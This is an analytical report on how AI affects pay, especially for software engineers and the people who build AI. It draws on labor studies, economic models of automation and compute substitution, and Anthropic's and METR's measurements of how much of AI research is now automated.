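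Humlum and Vestergaard found that using chatbots had an effect close to zero on earnings. They compared how each person's earnings had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and could rule out an average gain or loss of more than 2 percent. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9 percent more than comparable workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, and users without encouragement earned about 4 percent more. But both groups of users had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so data from a single year would make chatbots appear to raise pay.

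The result holds for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving over an hour a day. Estimates for single occupations are less precise, but none shows a significant effect, including the one for software developers. 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had made no difference to their earnings. In the 1980s, people who used computers at work earned more than people who didn't, and that difference also disappeared once researchers accounted for who was using them.

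AI users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees, and they tended to move into better-paid work where chatbots were more useful. Humlum and Vestergaard think AI may have given them access to expertise they lacked. That is plausible, but people often change occupation when someone offers them more money, so the 12 points are a poor measure of AI's contribution. A better comparison would be with people who changed occupation without using AI.

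Young people's employment has also declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that had adopted chatbots could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the total fall of about 0.6 points in the share of young workers. In the United States, by contrast, junior employment fell sharply from early 2023 at firms whose job postings showed that they were bringing in generative AI, while senior employment kept rising. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job postings reveal how much a firm uses AI, but firms that advertise for people to build AI into their operations may have gone further with it than firms that merely encourage staff to use a chatbot.

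A comparison between adopters and other firms also misses any effect that reaches both. A firm that has not adopted AI may still stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work next year. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. Their records also end a year before coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, began to spread through the software industry. The study is strong evidence that chatbots did not raise users' pay in Denmark over two years, but it provides only weak evidence about the effects of agents since then.

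### Software engineers

Software engineering is the large occupation closest to AI work, and AI can do more of its tasks than it can in most jobs. Employment of software engineers is still growing. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT than it would have without AI. Three years of this would leave about 9 percent fewer jobs than otherwise. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so the true slowdown may be smaller if some engineers have become self-employed.

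Employment has fallen most among beginners. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab showed that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen sharply since ChatGPT's release, while the next-youngest groups had shrunk modestly and the older groups had grown. For a while after the release, base pay rose somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the beginners firms stopped hiring were mainly the lower-paid ones, which would raise the group's average pay without raising anyone's salary.

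The US Bureau of Labor Statistics separates software developers from computer programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs. Programmers earn less, with a median of about $99,000 in May 2024 compared with $133,000 for developers, and their jobs were shrinking long before ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is speeding up this decline. They expect engineers to remain in demand because people are still needed to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

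They also argue that companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder Jack Dorsey said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who turned down a 75 percent raise to stay at Block, wrote that AI had brought "very limited gains in productivity." The offer suggests that Block still considered some of its technical staff very hard to replace. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. When Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, the press linked them to AI, but the chief executive denied the connection.

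Official filings contain even less evidence of layoffs caused by AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor found that by late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. The true number is probably higher, because companies fill in the form themselves and may prefer not to tick the box. But it would be odd for executives who tell investors that AI is replacing staff to hide it from the state.

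Employers have adjusted mainly by hiring less, so layoffs miss most of the effect. Executives also give conflicting accounts of how AI has affected headcount. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 percent of over 1,000 executives had made large reductions in headcount in anticipation of AI, and another 39 percent had made smaller ones, while only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. But *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which more than 90 percent of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over three years.

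The surveys must have sampled different groups, or their respondents must have understood the question differently. If anticipation is as common as the first survey implies, some young engineers have lost opportunities to AI that cannot yet do the job. In the second survey, 89 percent of respondents also reported no effect on labor productivity, which would help explain why so few workers who use AI have had a raise.

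### People who build AI

None of the payroll or register studies reports separate results for AI researchers or machine learning engineers. ADP's records classify jobs by a 2010 list of occupations, and the closest occupation in the Danish survey is software developer. The nearest category in American statistics is computer and information research scientists. Their median pay was about $141,000 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 6 percent more than that of software developers. That category includes many people who don't work on AI, and the figure excludes pay in company shares.

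Pay is far higher at the very top. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta, a competitor, had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was trying to recruit a few sought-after people, so the figure doesn't show what an ordinary machine learning engineer earns. But it suggests that averages describe this labor market poorly, because a handful of people can receive a large part of the gain.

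*The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Alekseeva et al., 2021) examined American job postings from 2010 to 2019. Postings that asked for AI skills offered 11 percent more than others at the same firm, but only 5 percent more than others with the same job title. Over half of the premium therefore came from the kinds of job that required AI skills. The remaining 5 percent may partly be pay for general ability, since employers who ask for machine learning may also expect candidates to be stronger in other ways.

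The postings also date from before ChatGPT. Employers were already offering higher pay for AI skills when AI could write almost no useful code, so the premium cannot all come from working alongside AI that does the rest of an engineer's job. The premium may have grown since, but comparing advertised salaries could not show whether AI's progress or the surge of investment in the industry caused the growth.

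### Telling the explanations apart

Of the rival explanations, a shortage of trained people is the easiest to reconcile with complementarity. As with task B, the shortage determines how long a raise lasts but does not have to be the cause of the raise.

An investment boom is harder to rule out as an explanation for the builders' pay. If complementarity is the cause, pay should rise most for people whose tasks AI development requires but AI cannot yet do. If AI companies simply have a lot of money to spend, pay should also rise for their recruiters and accountants, and it should fall for everyone when investors withdraw, even if the models keep improving. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because investors put in more money when researchers make better models.

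Selection accounted for about half of the apparent gain from complementing robots in Dutch factories and all of that from using chatbots in Denmark. There is no reason to expect less selection at AI companies, which go to great lengths to find exceptional people. Many of their researchers would have earned a lot in finance or elsewhere in software.

Higher interest rates are a poor explanation for anyone's gains, because they make expansion more expensive for technology firms and should hold down both pay and hiring. They are a more plausible explanation for young workers' losses, but the gap in young people's employment kept widening as rates stabilized and then fell.

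A study that separated these explanations would follow the same people over time and count their full pay, including shares. It would compare people whose remaining tasks depend on AI with colleagues at the same firm whose tasks don't, before and after the firm gained a new AI tool. Following individuals removes initial differences in ability, and comparing colleagues removes the effect of working for a rich employer. Some firms would also need to receive the tool earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, ideally by lottery, so that changes in interest rates and other national events affected both sets of firms alike. The lottery would have to cover whole firms or regions, because a trial that gave the tool to a few individuals would miss any change in market-wide wages.

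Humlum and Vestergaard come closest to isolating AI's effect on the pay of people who use it. They follow individuals, compare them within the same occupation and month, and check the result using only differences in employers' policies, which depend less on each worker's own prospects. But employers chose those policies, so access to chatbots wasn't random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparisons of firms that adopt AI with firms that don't have the same weakness, and are also limited by poor measures of adoption and effects that spill over to other firms.

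No study of this kind appears to exist for people who build AI. The ADP records could not support one in their present form, because they leave out pay in shares and don't identify the firms.

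## Why do the people who build AI gain, and what would end the gain?

In economic models, the people who build AI gain because nobody can make AI without them and every improvement in AI makes an hour of their work worth more. The gain ends when AI can do their tasks too. It may end sooner if their existing code keeps working so well that employers need little new code. Nobody has tracked AI researchers' pay closely enough to test these models, so the argument rests mostly on theory, along with a few estimates of how far researchers and chips can substitute for each other.

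### A model with three kinds of worker

Jackson and Kanik divide the economy into an industry that makes AI and an industry that makes final goods, meaning everything that people consume. The three kinds of worker are again replaceable workers such as translators, builders such as machine learning researchers, and other workers such as doctors. Builders can do useful work in both industries, while other workers can do it only in final goods.

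Some workers in the AI industry are replaceable. A routine coder, for example, may help to train, test or deploy the AI that competes with routine coders elsewhere. In this model, someone who works for an AI company is a builder only if AI can't do their tasks.

In one case that Jackson and Kanik plot, the economy has one unit of each kind of labor, and two fairly simple formulas describe production:

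AI output = *A* × √(replaceable labor × builders' labor)

Final output = ∛[(replaceable labor + AI) × builders' labor × other labor]

Each formula counts only the labor in its own industry. *A* is AI productivity, the amount of AI that one unit of replaceable labor and one unit of builders' labor make together. In the second formula, the plus sign means a unit of AI can take the place of a unit of replaceable labor. The multiplication signs mean final goods still require some of the builders' labor and some of the other workers' labor. The general versions replace the roots with exponents that can differ between inputs.

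Before AI, all three kinds of worker earn the same. To make *A* units of AI, a firm has to pay one replaceable worker and one builder, which costs as much as two replaceable workers. AI is worth making only if *A* is above 2, so firms start adopting it at that point.

Beyond that threshold, firms switch to AI until a replaceable worker costs no more than a unit of AI. Competition also pushes the price of AI down to the cost of the labor that makes it. Together, these conditions mean that builders earn (*A*/2)² times as much as replaceable workers, or 2.25 times as much when AI productivity (*A*) is 3.

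This ratio doesn't depend on the number of builders, which is surprising because a shortage of trained people usually has a large effect on pay. If more replaceable workers retrain as builders, builders' pay falls, but AI also gets cheaper, which lowers the pay of the remaining replaceable workers by the same proportion. Retraining still helps the people who do it. The result applies only while AI is still being adopted.

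Jackson and Kanik use the share of total income spent on AI to calculate what each group earns. In this example, builders receive a third of income plus half of that share, replaceable workers receive a third minus half of it, and other workers always receive a third. At an AI productivity of 3, spending on AI is 26 percent of income, so builders receive about 46 percent of income, replaceable workers 21 percent and other workers 33 percent.

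By the same formulas, total output has grown by about 5.5 percent at that point, and so has other workers' pay. Builders earn about 46 percent more than before AI, while replaceable workers earn 35 percent less.

Only 28 percent of the builders work in the AI industry at that stage. The rest earn just as much because employers that produce final goods have to match the AI industry's pay. The example is less realistic about replaceable workers. More than 60 percent of them have moved into making AI, and it is hard to imagine translators and clerks doing so in such numbers. Jackson and Kanik stress, however, that AI would have the same effect on relative pay even if the AI industry employed very few people.

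At an AI productivity of about 3.46, the last replaceable workers leave final goods production and adoption is complete. Builders then earn three times as much as replaceable workers, and from that point everyone's pay rises in step with output. Replaceable workers' pay returns to its pre-AI level only when AI productivity reaches about 21, six times the level at which adoption ended.

### The assumptions behind the builders' gain

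The result depends most on the assumption that AI cannot do the builders' tasks in either industry. Jackson and Kanik consider a version in which AI helps to make AI, but it replaces only the replaceable workers inside the AI industry. Builders do even better in that version, where adoption never ends and the pay gap keeps widening. At an AI productivity of 6, builders earn nine times as much as replaceable workers, compared with three times in the basic model.

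This model assumes that builders keep their advantage, since the machine takes over only their colleagues' work, so it can't show whether they would keep it if AI improved itself. Even under that assumption, their advantage over doctors and teachers has a limit. In the example, builders' share of income approaches two thirds and the other workers' share stays at one third, so builders never earn more than twice as much as the other workers.

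The general formulas also cover the opposite extreme, in which making AI requires no builders. Relative pay then doesn't change as AI improves, and every group's pay follows total output. The builders' premium in this model therefore comes entirely from their part in making AI. If their skills were only useful alongside AI, they would gain only as much as the doctors do.

A second assumption is that labor is the only input. The AI industry in the model uses no chips, electricity or other capital, and competition leaves no profit, so all income goes to workers by construction, however productive AI becomes. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that if making AI takes scarce computing infrastructure, energy, land or data, the owners of those inputs will receive part of the gain, but they don't calculate how much.

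In the model, a single company that controls AI makes less of it than competing firms would, charges more for it and keeps the difference as profit. Builders' pay still rises as AI improves, but by less, because the company hires fewer of them and takes into account that hiring more would push up their wages. Replaceable workers lose less because AI is more expensive. The actual industry probably lies between monopoly and full competition, with a few companies at the frontier that compete fiercely for researchers.

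The exact shape of the production functions matters less. Jackson and Kanik also vary how easily builders and replaceable workers can substitute for each other in making AI, and builders still gain relative to replaceable workers as AI improves.

### If AI could do the builders' tasks

Jackson and Kanik leave out the case in which AI replaces builders. The calculations below extend their example to that case and are only illustrative.

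At an AI productivity of 3, an hour of a builder's work costs 2.25 times as much as a unit of AI. If a new model needs three units of AI to do that hour of work, employers have no reason to switch, because the builder is cheaper. Once the work takes fewer than 2.25 units, AI is cheaper, and builders can then earn no more than the price of the AI that does their work. High pay therefore brings the replacement forward, since AI can be quite inefficient at a well-paid job and still cost less than the worker.

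Now suppose AI improves until one unit can do an hour of either replaceable or builders' work, including all the work of making AI. AI could then produce more AI without human labor, and its price would fall towards zero unless something else were scarce. In this illustration, chips are scarce, with only enough to run 1.25 units of AI, the amount the economy used when AI productivity was 3. The table sets each group's pay before AI at 100.

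| | Before AI | AI cannot do builders' tasks | AI does builders' tasks | AI does builders' tasks, ten times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders' pay | 100 | 146 | 85 | 52 |
| Replaceable workers' pay | 100 | 65 | 85 | 52 |
| Other workers' pay | 100 | 105 | 138 | 375 |
| Chip owners' share of income | 0% | 0% | 26% | 57% |

Builders lose 42 percent of their pay when AI takes over their tasks, and end up earning less than they did before AI existed. Replaceable workers get back some of what they lost, because AI is now split between two kinds of task and competes less in theirs. The economy still spends 26 percent of its income on AI, but that money now goes to the owners of the chips instead of the people who made AI.

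With ten times as many chips, the price of AI falls further, and the builders' pay falls with it to about half its original level. Output is nearly four times as high as before AI. Other workers gain greatly because AI makes everything except their own work abundant. They would lose that protection if AI could do every task.

The builders' losses in the table also depend on their being unable to move to better-paid jobs. If builders and replaceable workers could freely become doctors and teachers, everyone would earn 100 with the original number of chips, and the whole gain would go to the chip owners. With ten times as many chips, everyone would earn 163, which is more than builders earned at their peak. Losing a protected task therefore hurts people much less if they can quickly learn another that AI cannot do. In Humlum's estimates, robots in Denmark also did far more harm when workers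 could not change occupation.

### When old code competes with new

Builders' pay can fall even if AI never learns to do their job. Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs showed how in a 2015 paper, "Robots Are Us". In their model, programmers write code, and firms combine it with capital to automate production. Some of the code goes out of date each year because conditions change or it needs maintenance. The rest stays useful and adds to a growing stock.

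In the paper, a boom begins when code starts to last longer. Code becomes a better investment, so firms want more of it and bid up programmers' pay. Other workers' earnings rise as well, and people save and invest more. But the stock of old code keeps growing, and firms that already own most of the code they need have less reason to pay for more.

Suppose a firm needs 100 units of working code and half of it goes out of date each year. Its programmers write 50 units a year to keep up. Then code improves so that only a tenth goes out of date each year, and because code is now a better investment, the firm decides it wants 200 units. In the first year it still has 90 units and needs 110 more, so the work for programmers more than doubles. After that, it needs only 20 units a year to replace old code, 60 percent less than the original 50.

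During the boom, the programmers could not tell from their rising pay that they would later lose, because their pay would also rise if their skills permanently complemented the new technology. They lose because their past work, which the firm can reuse at almost no cost, substitutes for their current work.

How far this applies to AI depends on how quickly AI systems go out of date. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so their developers have to keep starting again, like programmers whose code doesn't last. If progress slowed, an existing model could stay useful for years and companies would need fewer people to improve it. But programmers in the economic model also have steady work keeping code up to date, and systems that learn from experience can do some of that updating themselves. AI that maintains its own code would remove this work as well.

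Kotlikoff has since revisited the paper in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, in light of AI that writes code. He is skeptical of models, such as Acemoglu and Restrepo's, in which new tasks keep appearing for people to do. He argues that AI can already out-innovate people in developing some kinds of product, and that very few people can invent new tasks or products. He also thinks such models overlook how automation can make future generations poorer, which would limit their demand for what the code produces. His objection that few people can invent is weaker than it looks, because one person can invent a job that a million others then do. AI's ability to innovate is a more serious problem for these models, since AI could then take over many new tasks as soon as they appeared.

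### When work produces the data that automates it

Workers may also undermine their own position by producing data. AI companies train models on recordings of people doing their jobs and on examples they pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which people and machines produce data on a task each time they perform it. The data makes machines better at the task, and once a machine becomes cheaper than a person, it takes over.

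Two numbers determine the eventual effect on wages: the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, and the return to data, η. The return to data is the percentage by which a machine's productivity in a task rises when the data on that task grows by 1 percent. Farboodi and colleagues assume that η lies between 0 and 1, so each doubling of the data brings the same percentage improvement but takes twice as much data as the last. If η is 0.2, doubling the data makes a machine about 15 percent more productive.

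When each task's data is useful only for that task and σ is no higher than 1/η, wages rise for a while and then level off as machines take over nearly every task. If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how useful their data is, people keep some tasks and wages can grow without limit.

With η at 0.2, the dividing line is an elasticity of 5, which is very high. Because η is below 1, the line is above 1, so wages eventually stagnate in every economy where tasks complement each other (an elasticity below 1). This reverses the usual reasoning about bottlenecks. People do more of the tasks that machines are bad at, which raises their pay at first, but the work also produces more data on those tasks, which lets the machines catch up.

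If tasks can easily replace one another, the economy can instead do more and more of what machines are already good at. The remaining tasks never generate enough data to automate them, and people keep doing them because there is too little demand for them to make a machine worthwhile.

But data on one task may also help machines with others, as when training on code improves a model's general reasoning. Farboodi and colleagues show that if every task can benefit from every other, even if only through a long chain of related tasks, machines eventually take over nearly everything for any value of σ. Long-run wages then stagnate too.

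Full automation can take an extremely long time in this model. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls as a power of time. Halving that share takes a further fifteen times as long as has already passed if η is 0.2, but only as long as has already passed if η is 0.5. The last few tasks could stay with people for generations or for a few years, depending on η, which nobody has measured well for whole occupations. Faster investment in machines would also speed up automation.

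The model describes average wages and treats all workers as equally able to do every remaining task, so it cannot show whether AI researchers would do better or worse than others. Its link between data and productivity is also a guess, based on how language models' prediction errors shrink with more data. Farboodi and colleagues admit that extending this pattern to the value of work in general is a substantial assumption. Still, the mechanism fits programming unusually well, because programmers record almost everything they do and a computer can often check whether their code works. It fits decisions about which large training run to start less well, because companies make few of them and may wait months to learn whether one was right.

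### Can chips replace researchers?

In the illustration above, income moved from builders to chip owners. How soon and how far income could shift this way depends on whether AI research needs people and chips together or can make up for less of one with more of the other.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a set of tasks that complement each other and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets each chip do more research work, which should make the tasks that only people can do a tighter bottleneck and raise their value. Greater capability shrinks the share of those tasks, so it should have the opposite effect on human researchers. The model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, even though that compute may strongly complement their labor.

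Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute compute for staff. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They measured how much more compute per employee the companies used as chips became cheaper relative to staff. If companies shift heavily towards whichever input gets cheaper, compute and staff are substitutes.

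On this measure, researchers and computing power are clearly substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. But when Whitfill and Wu instead assume that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useless without each other.

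The same records support both answers because the two versions measure the price of research differently, one by the price of a unit of compute and the other by the price of a full-size experiment. Labor's share of research spending fell over the period. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to a researcher's pay, so under the first version companies must have been replacing people with compute. But models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Under the second version, companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive, as they would if they could not do without them.

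Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This especially weakens the second version, because using the same ratio throughout fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so changes in headcount determine the result. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and for most companies the wages come partly from job advertisements and salary websites.

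Whitfill and Wu report that their checks lead to similar conclusions, but this is true only for the second version. When they calculate the cost of compute another way, the first version's elasticity drops to 0.89, which would make compute and labor mild complements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, now describes the findings as inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the ratio of one to three. A wrong ratio matters little if it stays the same from year to year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

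We can still work out what each answer would mean for pay. Cunningham and colleagues report that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Suppose labor starts with a third of research spending and the value of a given amount of research doesn't change. The next table, again only an illustration, shows how the value of an hour of research labor changes when a company has ten times as much of one input and the same amount of the other.

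| | Elasticity of 2.58 | Elasticity of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | Doubles | Triples |
| Ten times the research labor, supplied by AI | Falls by 36% | Falls to zero |

While people do the research, more chips make researchers more valuable whichever estimate is right, though the gain is larger if labor and compute need each other. The difference matters much more once AI can do the research. If labor can stand in for compute, extra researchers remain useful even when they outnumber the chips for their experiments, and human researchers keep most of their earlier pay. Researchers would lose the most if every idea needs an experiment, which is also the case that helps them most today. The extra researchers would then have no chips to test their ideas on, and the income would go to whoever owns the compute.

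Whether labor can replace compute in AI research also affects how soon AI could take over the rest of researchers' tasks. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if it can, AI that fully replaces researchers can set off an explosion of better software without more chips, as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If research needs both labor and compute, progress without more chips stalls unless discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that human researchers could have caused the explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A shortage of compute may therefore give researchers more years at high pay, followed by a steeper fall.

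Companies could learn much more from their own operations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. This would be expensive, but they suggest using AI labor to lower the cost. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling both helped far more than the two separate gains would suggest, researchers and compute would probably be complements.

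The fall to zero in the table is an extreme case, because AI researchers need chips too. A company has to choose whether to use each chip to run an AI researcher or an experiment. If experiments are the bottleneck, the company will stop adding AI researchers well before their work becomes worthless. As at task B, a human researcher can then earn up to what the chips needed to replace that person could bring in elsewhere. This cap falls whenever better software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers.

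## How much of AI work does AI already do?

At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code and leads about a quarter of research and development, while people still set the goals. Since late 2025, the company's models have improved about twice as fast as before, a much smaller change than the growth in code would suggest. OpenAI and Google appear to have published nothing as detailed, so most of what outsiders know about AI's role in AI work is about Anthropic.

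AI's effect on pay depends on which part of the work it takes over. An engineer who hands the coding to AI may become more valuable, as the worker at task B did when a machine took over task A. But if AI can lead whole projects, the engineer has much less left to offer an employer.

### Code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company accepted into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. If anything, 80 percent is too low, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from other software. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

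The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Engineers also use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic presents them as work that nobody would have done without Claude, so the estimate doesn't measure labor saved.

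Faster coding also does little to speed up the rest of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half reviewing it, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the writing instantaneous, the same work takes half a week, so the engineer can at most double the number of finished projects. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company has given Claude part of the reviewing too. It found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

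In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, interprets the claim more strictly. If AI quadruples productivity, Anthropic should be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for technical staff who do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, had similar doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. It criticized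 the small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

### Experiments and research decisions

Anthropic describes how work there changes over a career. Beginners carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on. Claude is now very good at carrying out specified tasks and increasingly good at working out how to reach a given goal.

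Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can speed up the training of its real models by a similar amount. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people.

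A more ambitious trial gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, recovered 97 percent.

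The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and used about $18,000 of compute. Two people earning the $141,000 median salary of American computer research scientists cost about $5,400 a week. The agents therefore cost more than two researchers on median pay, though they achieved far more, and Anthropic's own researchers probably earn well above the median. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a clear score makes it much easier for agents to improve by trial and error.

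Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It picked 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only what came before, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude's choice better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

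The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so the 64 percent does not show that Claude has better judgment than they do. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and Claude's suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, Claude would win about 42 percent overall. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is still a real improvement on the kind of decision that many people expect humans to keep making the longest.

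### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's report cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks. It estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

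METR can check the answers to the new tasks, and its measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. Ordinary office work allows fewer failures. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its own index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its staff's work in November 2026. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Because Epoch AI does research and analysis, this result is a useful warning against assuming that a model with a 27-hour time horizon can replace a researcher for three days.

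### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The first measure uses a scale of automation levels, on which the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent. Campbell (2026) reported the 26 percent figure for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

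The 26 percent presumably corresponds to Level 4 on the scale. Level 5 was still at zero. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan finds the definition of Level 5 somewhat unclear, but takes it to mean that AI completes a task fully autonomously, which is much less than building its own successor.

Together, the share of code and the 26 percent suggest that Claude does a lot of work on projects that people still lead. That is good for those people's pay as long as a person has to lead. But the share that AI leads has also risen quickly, and it covers more of what an experienced engineer is paid for.

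The share of tasks that AI leads can be misleading if the tasks differ in size. If AI leads 26 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 74 tasks that each take eight hours, AI leads 26 percent of the tasks but only about 4 percent of the work measured in hours. AI's share of the hours could also be higher than its share of the tasks, if people keep many small decisions and hand over the long projects. Anthropic also reported these figures about itself, though it plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor measures like these from inside the company.

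Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend in a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By his extrapolation, Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Less than a year of data from one company is weak evidence for such a forecast, especially if AI has taken over the easiest tasks first.

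### Has progress sped up?

If AI is doing a large part of AI research, the models should be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to find out whether they are. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

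METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table shows how fast Anthropic's scores have grown since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
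| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR says the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz points out that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that someone who looked only at public models could conclude there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting acceleration.

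Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started to build models that reason at length before they answer. AI was contributing little to research at that time. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it mostly covers the period after this earlier acceleration, and the new acceleration is an increase over that already faster pace.

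METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration started.

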